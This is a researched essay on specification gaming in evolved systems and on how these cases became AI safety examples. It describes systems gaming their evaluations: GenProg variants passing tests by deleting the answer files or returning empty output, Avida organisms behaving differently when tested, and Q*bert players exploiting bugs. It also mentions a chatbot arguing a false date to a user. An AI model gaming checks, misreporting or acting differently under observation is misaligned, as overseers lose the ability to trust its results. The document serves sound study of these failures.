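# "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution": evolved systems that exploited their simulators and fitness functions

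## Karl Sims's virtual creatures and the exploits of simulated physics

In 1994, Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher at Thinking Machines Corporation, published a system that evolved both the bodies of virtual creatures, built from jointed blocks, and the networks of neurons that moved them. His film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), which runs about four minutes, showed them swimming, walking, jumping, following a light and fighting over a green cube. The contemporary written record consists of two technical papers from the same year, one presented at the SIGGRAPH graphics conference and one published in the proceedings of the Artificial Life IV workshop. Some of the creatures also earned high scores in ways that Sims had not intended. Most of these exploits reached print through *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection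 of researchers' own stories about evolutionary algorithms, which copy candidate solutions with random changes and keep the ones that score best. Sims was one of its co-authors. Its account of his work overlaps with the 1994 papers less than one might expect.

### How the system worked

Each creature began as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node specified a rigid block's dimensions, the type and limits of the joint that attached it to its parent, and how many times to repeat the block if the arrows led back to it. To grow a body, the program followed the arrows from a root node, adding blocks as it went. A single node could therefore produce four legs or a tail of shrinking segments.

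Every node also carried its own small graph of neurons, which the program copied along with the block. Sensors supplied joint angles, contacts and the direction of a light. The neurons computed simple functions of these inputs (sums, thresholds, sine waves), and effectors turned the results into forces at the joints. Sims capped each force in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks connected at the joint, while mass grew with volume, so a small block could receive more force per kilogram than a large one.

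A typical population held 300 creatures. The program simulated each for about ten seconds of virtual time and computed its fitness, the automatic score that determines which creatures reproduce. The top fifth survived, and their offspring filled the remaining places. Creatures with higher scores had more offspring. About 40 percent of the offspring came from a single parent, and the rest combined the graphs of two parents. Random mutations altered the copied graphs. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

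Sims scored swimmers on the speed of their centre of mass, walkers on the same speed without its vertical component, and jumpers on the greatest height reached by the lowest part of the body. He had to refine even these simple measures. He gave more weight to a swimmer's speed late in the test so that a single shove at the start would not produce a good score, and he measured distance from the starting point so that swimming in circles would not raise the score.

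### Tall creatures that fell over

According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures in the first attempts at walking evolved to be tall and rigid, without limbs or snake-like motions. When the simulation began, they fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which let them use their speed to travel further along the ground.

Selection favoured height because a taller body moves farther when it falls. When a thin pole of height H falls flat without its foot slipping, its centre of mass moves sideways by H/2, so a pole twice as tall moves twice as far. Falling also needs no controller. Every mutation that lengthened the body a little raised the score a little, whereas a leg is useless until something moves it in a sensible rhythm.

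Sims's 1994 SIGGRAPH paper supports this story. He wrote that it can be necessary to stop creatures from gaining speed by simply falling over, so before the test began, the program ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum. A frictionless floor cannot push a body sideways, so a tall creature's centre of mass drops straight down as it collapses. The somersaults do not appear in either 1994 paper, but Lehman and colleagues print pictures of one and link to a video.

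Sims guarded against the same trick in the contests over the cube. He placed a slanting plane in front of each contestant's starting zone, so that a taller creature had to start further back, and he let gravity settle each body beforehand. In the Artificial Life paper, he called falling onto the cube an inelegant strategy that these measures helped to prevent. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles wrote in *The Power of Simulation*, an essay of the late 1990s, that creatures evolved to exceptional heights and won the cube by falling on it, and she cited the page on which Sims described the precaution. Sims may well have seen this happen, but he did not report it on that page.

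Taylor and Massey met the same general problem when they independently rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. As they report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, they used a commercial physics engine and again scored creatures by how far they moved. Some swimmers gave one push and then drifted to a halt. Others started the test folded up and opened out in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass and counted as travel. Giving more weight to the later part of the test, as Sims had done, helped only somewhat, because populations that settled on the one-push trick early often had no easy way to evolve anything better.

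### Twitching swimmers and the Euler method

These creatures all obeyed the laws of physics. A real tower would also fall over, and the fault was in how the creatures were scored. The swimmers in the next story, by contrast, were simulator exploits, because their speed depended on an error in the simulated physics.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator at first used the Euler method, the simplest way to calculate motion from forces. The method treats a body part's current speed and acceleration as constant for a short time, then calculates its new position and speed. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors accumulated in fast movement. Some creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly gained energy from these errors and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

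A worked example shows why twitching pays. It is an illustration, and the numbers are not Sims's. Let a block swing back and forth like a weight on a spring, with angular frequency ω. If its position is x and its speed is v, one Euler step gives

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + ω²x²). Substituting the new values into this formula cancels the cross terms and gives the old energy multiplied by 1 + (ωh)². That factor is always greater than one, so the energy grows on every step, at every point of the swing. A real swing of this kind would keep its energy constant.

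If h is 1/30 of a second, each second takes thirty steps. At ω = 2 radians per second, about one cycle every three seconds, each step multiplies the energy by 1.0044, and thirty steps multiply it by about 1.14. At ω = 20, about three cycles per second, each step multiplies the energy by 1.44, and thirty steps multiply it by about 60,000.

So a tenfold rise in frequency turns a 14 percent leak into explosive growth. In simulated water, drag would absorb much of the surplus, so a swimmer would gain far less than this bare oscillator. But drag could also turn the surplus into thrust, because a part that beats faster pushes harder against the water. Small parts would be the best suited to shaking, because Sims's rule for muscle strength allowed them the most force for their mass.

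The story is physically plausible, but the historical evidence for it is weaker. Neither of the 1994 papers describes the twitching swimmers, and both report a different integrator, the Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method. That method evaluates the forces several times within each step, estimates its own error and shortens the step when the error grows. For the oscillator above, a fourth-order Runge-Kutta step of the same length would change the energy by a few percent over the second, even at ω = 20, so twitching would have given creatures almost no advantage in the published system.

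The most likely way to reconcile the accounts is that the exploit occurred in an earlier version of the program, and that Sims changed the integrator because of it or similar trouble. The word "first" in the 2018 account fits this reading. So does a warning in both papers, quoted by Hayles, that bugs that leak energy, or even round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Sims added that this was a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics program, which sounds as if he was speaking from experience. Still, the story of the Euler method and the twitching parts, which later lists of such exploits repeat, seems to rest on what Sims told his co-authors more than twenty years afterwards. That is a good first-hand account, but no text from the time describes the event.

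Taylor and Massey met the same weakness in another form when some of their creatures moved with forces too great for the physics engine to resolve at its step of 0.05 seconds. Numerical errors accumulated until the body parts flew off in random directions. To catch this, they counted the engine's warnings for each creature, aborted any test in which the count passed a threshold, and watched for sudden high speeds. They expected any physics engine used with an evolutionary algorithm to need similar checks. Their results are good evidence that evolutionary search runs into conditions that make a simulator unstable, but weaker evidence that such conditions raise a creature's fitness score, because Taylor and Massey discarded those creatures and did not report what they would have scored.

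### Jumpers that hit themselves

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" reports that Sims's jumping creatures exploited a bug in the code that detected collisions and responded to them. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air. Sims then fixed the code, and ordinary jumping evolved.

The SIGGRAPH paper also does not mention this incident. Its only comment on the jumpers is that they showed less variety than the swimmers and walkers. But a similar story was circulating two decades before the 2018 collection. Hayles described creatures that grew paddle-like appendages and travelled by hitting themselves with them, and she blamed a bug in how the simulated world conserved momentum. Her explanation is sound. When two parts of one body collide, they push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so the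 blow cannot by itself move the body's centre of mass. If a program computes the two forces even slightly unequal, every blow gives the body a net push.

Hayles gave page references for the neighboring claims but not for the one about the paddles, and the self-hitting creatures don't appear in either of Sims's papers. She thanked a colleague, Nicholas Gessler, for showing her Sims's videotape and for years of conversation about the subject, so she probably got the story from the tape or from him. It may be another description of the collision bug, or it may describe a separate fault. Either way, people were telling a story of this type within a few years of the experiments. Sims also links from the film's page to a reel of "bloopers", outtakes of creatures cheating in unexpected ways, so the evidence for exploits in his experiments includes footage as well as recollection.

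### Two ways to score a jump

Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague, another co-author of the 2018 collection, later evolved virtual creatures for jumping in a different simulator. Lehman and colleagues report that he tried two ways of scoring the jumps and that both failed.

His first score was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. A few produced tall, motionless towers, which scored well because their centre of gravity was high from the start and this starting height was not subtracted.

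To close the loophole, Krcah scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Extremely tall creatures then appeared, with scores almost ten times better than before. He discovered why only when he watched them. The body was a long thin pole with a few heavy blocks on top, like a head. At the start, the creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block Krcah was measuring, up through the air.

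Sims's own jumping score looks almost identical, but it used the height of the lowest part of the body. This most naturally means whichever part is lowest at each moment, so the score is the maximum over time of the minimum height over parts. A somersaulting pole scores almost nothing on this measure, because its head is near the floor when its foot is high. Krcah instead picked the block that was lowest at the first instant and tracked that same block throughout. For the same movement, his score is never lower than Sims's, and it can be higher by about the length of the body. The two scores nearly agree for a creature that stays upright, which is presumably why the change seemed harmless. As with the falling towers, the simulated physics was not at fault, so a better simulator would not have helped.

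### Robots that vibrated across the floor

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small elastic cells. Their simulator saved computing time by estimating how short its time steps needed to be. It used shorter steps for bodies with more cells, which it treated as less stable. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution then reduced the robots to a handful of cells. The resulting steps were so long that the bottom cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the program detected a collision. The program pushed the cells back up, they sank in again, and the robot vibrated along the floor.

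The arithmetic of the Euler example also applies to contact with the floor. Suppose the floor pushes back like a stiff spring of frequency ω, a common way to simulate contact, and a cell moving at speed v passes through the surface for one full time step h before the simulator detects it. The cell is now a distance vh deep but has not slowed down. The spring therefore holds energy that did not come from the cell's motion, and the total energy has again grown by the factor 1 + (ωh)². Selection drove up ω in Sims's swimmers and h in Cheney's robots, because Cheney's simulator set the time step according to the shape of the body, which could evolve.

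The team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step. The account of these fixes is firsthand, because Cheney and the three colleagues who wrote the original 2013 paper with him also co-wrote the 2018 collection.

A bug can also be in software that the researchers did not write. NERO, a video game released in 2005, let players evolve teams of simulated robots while the game ran. Players set up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development the robots kept evolving a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. The cause was a little-known bug in Torque, the game engine the team had used. After the developers fixed it, the robots went around the walls.

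### The aircraft brake

The last of these cases is the hardest to reconcile with its sources. Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, to control a brake for landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the program sets the pressure on the two drums that release it. In Lehman and colleagues' account, Feldt ran this in 1997 and expected a slow search, but almost at once got programs with nearly perfect scores. He eventually found that they produced forces so large that the force calculation overflowed and sometimes returned zero, which counted as no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

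Lehman and colleagues label the episode a floating-point overflow and explain that numbers too large to store "roll over" to zero. Whole numbers can do this on a computer, but a standard floating-point result that is too large becomes a special value, infinity. Infinity could still lead to a good score. A finite number divided by infinity is zero, and infinity minus infinity gives a value called "not a number", which would make a test of whether the force exceeds its limit come out false. Either could have happened inside Feldt's simulator, and so could an overflow in a whole-number variable, but these are guesses.

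*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), which the collection cites for the experiment, puts the brake on a runway, whereas the 2018 account puts it on an aircraft carrier. The programs worked with floating-point numbers and set the pressure again every 10 metres of cable. Feldt had converted an existing simulator from C to Java and ran it in steps of 62.5 milliseconds. A program incurred penalties if the aircraft ran past 335 metres, if the force in the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons, if the pilot felt more than 2.8 g, or if the load on the hook exceeded the aircraft's structural limit.

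An aircraft that meets no braking force does not stop, and under the 1998 scoring an overrun received at least 80 percent of the maximum for the first of those penalties, so zero force throughout could not have earned a perfect score. Either the program recorded zero force where it checked for strain while the aircraft still slowed, or an earlier scoring rule penalized overruns less heavily. Lehman and colleagues place the fault in the calculation for the moment when the hook catches the cable, which is consistent with the first explanation.

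Feldt's published results do not look like they came from a broken simulator. He evolved 80 programs and tested each on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. The best failed 392 times and the average program about 1,300 times, mostly for understandable reasons, such as braking light, fast aircraft too hard. Neither his description of the simulator nor his results include an overflow. The same is true of *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), which analyses 400 programs for the same brake. If the near-perfect programs of 1997 existed, he most likely found and fixed the fault before the runs he reported.

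Feldt does seem to have drawn a lesson in the 1998 paper, where he insisted that the environment that scores the programs must be free of errors. He called it "a single point of failure", since every candidate passes through it. He later used evolution's tendency to exploit such errors as a way of finding them. His doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), presented a search system, modelled on biological evolution, that looked for tests that expose faults. In a case study, the system found faults in both a piece of software and its specification. Lehman and colleagues trace this research back to the brake experiment.

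## Programs, digital organisms and game players that beat their tests

Feldt's warning about the environment that scores evolved programs also applies to environments without physics, such as a set of software tests, a rule for removing mutants or the points counter of a video game. In the following cases, the weakness was in the evaluation itself.

### GenProg and the missing half of the sorting test

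GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues introduced in 2009, repairs faulty programs by evolution. A user supplies the program and a set of tests. The program passes most of the tests, which check behaviour that the repair should preserve, and fails at least one because of the bug. GenProg makes variants by deleting, copying and swapping pieces of the program's code, keeps the ones that pass the most tests, and stops when a variant passes them all.

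Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, applied the method to the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. Each program typically came with only six tests, five that the original passed and one that it failed. The fitness function was a weighted sum of the tests passed, and the test that the original failed generally had more weight.

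*Automatic Programming* (2024) describes any test suite as an incomplete specification, so a repair that passes every test may still fail on other inputs. Its example is a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides and is checked with six tests. A program that merely stored the six answers would pass all of them.

According to Lehman and colleagues, MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list passes because it contains no number that is larger than the next one. A full test of sorting must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

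### Deleted answers and sleeping programs

In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate full marks.

This could happen if a script counted the differences printed by diff, a Unix program commonly used to compare files. If one of the files is missing, diff prints only an error message, on a separate channel, so the script would count zero differences, the same as for a perfect match. This is only a possible mechanism, since no published account gives the code.

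In a third project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a candidate could use, to stop runaway programs. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which use almost no processor time however long they run. A limit on elapsed time stops such programs. Schulte and colleagues had adopted an eight-second limit of this kind because compilers often stalled on the mutated code.

The collection cites the 2010 paper for the story about deleted files and a 2013 keynote by Weimer for the other two stories. The 2010 paper doesn't mention any deleted files, but it describes conditions in which a program variant could delete the test files. The variants could execute arbitrary code, and the researchers ran them in a virtual machine, which protected the host computer but not necessarily the test files. The printed text of Weimer (2013), *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call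 to Arms*, contains only an abstract and references. The abstract mentions a frank discussion of mistakes, "time permitting", but includes none of the stories.

They are in the slides, where Weimer told the sorting story and added that more tests produced a better repair. He described the deletion as a repair that removed the trusted output and printed nothing. He linked it to work on binary and assembly code, so the collection's citation at least leads to the right project. The detail that every other candidate also got a perfect score comes from the 2018 account, which Schulte, Forrest and Weimer co-wrote.

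The sleeping programs appear in one line of a list of hazards, which also includes programs that killed the shell that launched them and programs that emailed developers so much that Amazon warned the team about spam. Neither the slides nor the collection gives a sleeping program's score. Such a program prints nothing, so it could pass only tests that accept empty output. This is good evidence that candidates got around the processor limit, but weaker evidence that doing so raised their fitness.

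### What else passed GenProg's tests

Weimer also described failures that the collection left out. The web server nullhttpd had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. The team supplied five tests, such as fetching a page, and GenProg closed the hole by removing POST. With a sixth test, it produced a good repair. Schulte and colleagues had acknowledged in 2010 that a repair could damage behaviour that no test checked, but they wrote that this had "not been a problem in practice". Weimer placed the loss of POST on GenProg's "Day 1", so they were probably referring only to the assembly-level work.

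Another repair made the program crash every time. GenProg and the test software for the programming language PHP had different ways of reading the number Unix returns when a process ends, so a crash counted as a pass. The lowest bits of this number record the signal that killed the process, if any, and the next eight bits hold the exit code, in which zero means success. An illegal memory access produces signal 11, but software that shifts the number by eight bits to read the exit code discards the 11 and gets zero. Weimer blamed a miscommunication over bit shifting, which fits this explanation.

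He proposed asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes can pass a given test. These checks are easy to do before a search begins, and they would have exposed several of the faults above.

The strongest evidence for the general pattern comes from published studies of GenProg's patches. In its best-known result, GenProg repaired 55 of 105 defects in eight open-source programs, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014). GenProg counts a defect as repaired when a variant passes the tests. *Astor* (2018) reports that Qi and colleagues later examined patches from GenProg and two similar systems and found that the vast majority avoided the bug simply by deleting functionality. The removal of POST was therefore a typical outcome.

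### Ofria's mutants

Charles Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. His experiment used Avida, a system in which the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. An organism that performs certain logical tasks on the numbers it receives gets extra processor time, so it replicates faster. At high mutation rates, organisms can become more robust to mutations, but they also evolve to perform more tasks. Ofria wanted to separate the two effects by preventing any further rise in the replication rate.

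Lehman and colleagues describe how Ofria's system paused after every mutation and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. The system then deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise again. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers and replicated quickly otherwise. The system set no minimum replication rate, so it kept mutants that did not replicate in the test.

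He then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main population. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism can do this by making a task depend on its random inputs, for example by performing it only when an input number is odd.

A toy calculation shows why this works. Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability p in each environment, and its parent never performs it. The mutant passes the test if it happens not to perform the task there, which has probability 1 − p. It then performs the task in the main population with probability p. The chance that both happen is

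p(1 − p)

This is zero at p = 0, because a mutant that never performs the task gains nothing by getting in, and zero at p = 1, because a mutant that always performs it never gets in. It peaks at ¼ when p = ½. Lehman and colleagues also use one half, as an example rather than a measured value.

The best value of p in a real population would depend on how often the organisms face the test. Ofria's system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so a mutant that got through could leave exact copies that faced no test. Suppose that performing the task doubles an organism's offspring in that generation. After t generations without a new mutation, a mutant's expected number of descendants, relative to an organism that never performs the task, is

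(1 − p)(1 + p)ᵗ

For t of at least 1, this is highest at p = (t − 1)/(t + 1), which is 0.5 for three generations between tests and 0.8 for nine. With only one generation between tests, the best p is zero, so the trick gives no advantage.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Because this measured replication where the organisms lived, behaving differently in a separate test no longer helped them.

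### Why "playing dead" is a description of selection

Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms were in effect "playing dead" in front of a predator. The phrase describes the outcome well, but it can suggest that the organisms understood the test and meant to deceive.

Selection is enough to explain what happened. An Avida organism is a list of instructions, typically about fifty at the start of an experiment. Random mutations sometimes make a program's behaviour depend on the numbers it receives, and a few of these mutations will happen to stop it from copying itself when it receives the test's numbers. Ofria's rule removed mutants that copied themselves quickly in the test, while competition in the main population favoured organisms that copied themselves quickly there. This left programs that were slow in the test and fast in the main population. No organism needed to represent Ofria,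 the test or its own survival, and nothing in the experiment suggests that any did.

This story was in print long before the collection. The science writer Carl Zimmer told it in Discover (2005), in an article based on interviews with the Avida team. The article was the cover story of the February issue (Zimmer 2005, *Aliens Invade East Lansing*). Ofria said that he had tested each mutant and killed it if the mutation was beneficial, and that the organisms had evolved to detect the test from the numbers he fed them. He gave them the line "Let's play dead." The story soon reached the technology site Slashdot, where Ofria joined the discussion.

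In the Discover article, the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, whereas in the 2018 version they stopped replicating. Organisms that stopped processing numbers would lose their bonus but might still replicate. Either behaviour would have passed the test. The randomised inputs, the part-time performance of tasks and the final fix appear only in the 2018 version.

O'Neill's *Digital Evolution* (2003) also provides independent evidence that the laboratory used this kind of procedure. In it, Ofria's collaborator Richard Lenski described an experiment that tested every new mutation and allowed or disallowed it according to its effect on fitness. Lenski wanted to learn how much neutral and harmful mutations matter for long-term adaptation, and he did not mention any organisms that evaded the test.

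### Food, poison, food, poison

Ofria's first test failed because its inputs never changed. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune met a similar problem in research published in 2015. They were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. Their evolved networks saw a series of objects, chose whether to eat each one, and received rewards for eating food and punishments for eating poison. In every generation, the researchers changed which objects were edible, so that each network had to learn the answers during its lifetime instead of inheriting them.

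Lehman and colleagues report that some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do well by reversing its most recent reward, without identifying either one. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order.

If first encounters count towards the score, a network that exploits the alternation will on average outscore one that learns each object separately. The network that learns each object separately has to guess the first time it encounters each one, and with equal numbers of food and poison items it will guess wrong about half the time. The network that exploits the alternation needs to guess at most once, at the start of the series.

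### The tic-tac-toe player

Risto Miikkulainen's 1997 graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament between programs the students had written to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Most entries searched through possible moves, but one was a neural network evolved with SANE, a method researchers had earlier used for the board game Othello.

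The network output the coordinates of its move through units with an exponential activation function, so it could play squares very far away. According to Lehman and colleagues, it evolved to move to a distant square immediately, which won many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

The exponential function makes such moves easy to reach. For hypothetical inputs of 3 and 12, a unit's outputs would be about 20 and 163,000. A program that stored a square board of the larger width at one byte per square would need about 26 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997. A program that listed only the occupied squares would have needed almost no extra memory.

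Every square exists on an unlimited board, so the moves that Lehman and colleagues call "non-existent" were arguably legal and the fault lay in the opponents' code. Evolution could favour such distant moves only if they won games during training, so the network must have trained against programs that crashed in this way, or against something similar. The collection leaves out this step and does not identify those opponents or the student behind the entry. The papers it cites are about SANE, not the tournament.

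### Two ways to score in Q\*bert

In the video game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by landing on every cube to change its colour. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks to play the Atari version. Their program made 798 copies of a network, randomly changed each copy's roughly 1.7 million parameters, and let each copy play one game, with the game's score as the fitness function. It then moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50 copies and repeated the process. A training run took ten hours on 400 processors.

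One evolved player gathered some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. Instead, it waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player lost a life but earned enough points from the enemy to gain another, so it could repeat the trick. Lehman and colleagues instead attribute the trick to a known bug that kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. If the original account is right, the player made good use of the rules. The training setup also allowed the trick because an episode continued after the player lost a life.

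The other exploit clearly did involve a bug. The player completed the first level and then jumped around in what looked like a random pattern. Instead of the game advancing to the second level, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before the 25,000-move limit ended the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened. According to the 2018 collection, neither did the game's original developers, although they had worked on a different version.

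Lehman and colleagues say that this raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The higher figure comes from a single successful game, though, and the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 evaluation games, which differed only in their opening moves. Its mean score across the 30 games was 263,242, still about eleven times the old record. The reported mean and spread are consistent with eight games at roughly 970,000 and 22 at a few thousand. Two other training runs with the same settings produced networks that averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

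Chrabaszcz and colleagues presented the exploits as a strength of their method and did not report a fix. Their view is reasonable if the task is to maximise the score, but the result would be a failure for someone who wanted a network that could play Q\*bert as people do.

### How well documented each case is

The table ranks the cases from published and repeatable to recollection only.

| Case | Best written account | Main weakness |
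|---|---|---|
| 1. Q\*bert | Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2018, with scores, public code and videos | Only one of three training runs found the million-point bug |
| 2. GenProg | Weimer's slides, 2013 | A line or two per story, without code or scores |
| 3. Ofria's mutants | Discover, 2005, and Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | The second half of the story rests on the 2018 account |
| 4. Alternating food | Lehman and colleagues, 2018, co-written by all three experimenters | Told afterwards, without data from the failed runs |
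| 5. Tic-tac-toe | Lehman and colleagues, 2018, co-written by the course's teacher | Recalled after 21 years, with no training details |

GenProg ranks above Ofria's experiment because Weimer himself described the tests and the faulty repairs to a technical audience within a few years of the work. Ofria's experiment was reported earlier, but in a journalist's account that omits the most interesting details. It would be one of the easier cases to repeat, since the Avida software is free and the 2018 account specifies both the faulty test and the fix. Rerunning the tic-tac-toe tournament would require the other students' programs.

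## How the stories became standard examples in AI safety, and what changed in the retelling

AI safety researchers were trading such stories well before the 2018 collection. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a 2011 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI risk, retold a parable about a US Army neural network. The network was supposed to find tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The post asked for real cases in which such a mistake had done serious damage, and readers suggested a face-tracking camera and spam filters that hid important emails.

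Stuart Armstrong later posted a short list on the same forum, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*. It included a program that paused Tetris so that it would never lose, and a simulated cyclist that rode in circles because it earned reward for approaching its goal and no penalty for moving away. In the comments, one reader quoted Sims's 1994 remark about creatures that gain speed by falling over, and added that, as far as they could recall, the first winners had grown very tall and toppled towards the target. The reader separated what Sims had printed from what they remembered hearing, but later versions of these stories were often less careful.

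When Lehman and colleagues released their collection in March 2018, Armstrong recommended it in *The many ways AIs behave badly*. He stressed that the stories described what existing programs had done and were not theoretical arguments about a future superintelligence. On 2 April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list that combined the new collection with lists by several other people. She invited readers to submit more cases.

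The press covered the list within months. Simonite (2018) wrote about it in Wired that August and quoted Catherine Olsson, a Google researcher who had contributed to it: "Today's algorithms do what you say, not what you meant." Kotaku Australia reported renewed interest after the game developer Jim Crawford shared the list on Twitter, and Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* introduced it to electronics hobbyists. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also brought specification gaming to policymakers with its brief *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*.

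### What counts as gaming

To pass Krakovna's test, a behaviour must literally satisfy the stated objective without solving the problem the designer intended, and it must clearly be a hack, not just a poor solution. She conceded that the category is somewhat vague.

One copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. About 25 involve evolutionary computation, and 14 of those came from Lehman and colleagues. In a later copy, headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*, 26 of 69 entries are labelled evolutionary or genetic. Its newest entries, from 2023, include language models, such as a Microsoft chatbot that tried to convince a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future.

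Some entries are borderline cases of the definition. In one, a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open. In another, a genetic algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillator produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The circuit did oscillate, so whether it failed depends on whether it was meant to work away from those computers.

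The line between gaming and learning from biased data is also unclear. Hackaday's article said the list included a skin-cancer classifier that treated rulers in photographs as a sign of malignancy, but the 2021 copy has no such entry. The 2021 copy does include the networks that exploited the alternation of food and poison, which are missing from the later copy. Krakovna may have decided that learning from badly arranged data is a different fault, though neither copy includes an explanation.

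The sources for the entries also vary widely. Some are technical papers with videos. One entry describes a genetic algorithm that inferred the labels of images from where the files sat on a hard drive. It is based on a Hacker News comment under an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees. Another entry, about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back, is based on a tweet.

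### DeepMind's case for taking simulator bugs seriously

An obvious objection to many of the evolutionary entries is that a robot in a real room cannot exploit a collision bug, so a bug in a simulator need not worry anyone who plans to use AI in the world.

In *Specification gaming*, an article on DeepMind's website, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) discussed a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argued that the underlying problem was a "failure of abstraction". The designer had assumed that the simulator's physics was sound, but the robot's behaviour depended on a flaw in it. Someone designing a system to manage real traffic might similarly assume that the routing software has no security holes. Such assumptions are hard to check because most of them never occur to the designer.

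This is a good answer to the claim that simulator exploits are irrelevant, because it explains how the same kind of mistake could matter elsewhere. But it doesn't show how often real systems contain a false assumption that an optimiser can find and exploit. A simulator makes the search unusually easy, since a program can try millions of strange movements there using very few resources.

Krakovna and colleagues also warned that better algorithms can make a flawed objective more dangerous. A weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole that a stronger one finds, and settle for something close to what the designer wanted. They added that a system acting in the real world might alter its stored objective, which they called reward tampering, whereas an agent in a sealed simulator cannot affect its own task specification. GenProg had already come close to reward tampering when a candidate program,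 produced only by random edits and selection, deleted the files of correct answers used to score it.

### How the details changed

The 2021 copy of the list says that Feldt's aircraft-braking programs got perfect scores, when their scores were nearly perfect. By April 2018, readers of *(they first learned to manipulate time to make this possible)* (2018), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, were quoting the line "The pilot would die but, hey, perfect score." One reader objected that the system contained no pilot. That is true, but the joke had some basis because Feldt's published scoring penalised programs for the g-forces a pilot would feel.

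The source of the twitching swimmers story was lost in two steps. The 2021 copy lists "Sims, 1994" as the original source, with a link to the SIGGRAPH paper, but credits Lehman and colleagues in a separate column. The later copy cites only the Sims paper, which does not contain the story.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer whose collection of cases fed into Krakovna's list, quotes another account of a numerical exploit from the same period. Danny Hillis, the co-founder of Thinking Machines, recalled that early walking machines evolved on one of the company's computers exploited a round-off error that the programmers did not know existed. His account makes it more likely that something of the kind happened. But Hillis described walkers and a hardware rounding error, while the 2018 account has swimmers and a crude integration method, so it is unclear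 whether the two accounts describe the same event.

One retelling also improved a citation. Krakovna's list cites Weimer's 2013 keynote, where he told the GenProg story about deleted files, instead of the 2010 paper that Lehman and colleagues cited.

Copying errors occur too. The 2021 copy has an entry about a computer game whose creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves, and another about simulated animals that lived by eating their own young. In the later copy, the suffocation entry keeps its title and citation but describes the animals that ate their young. Whoever made the later copy may have introduced the mistake.

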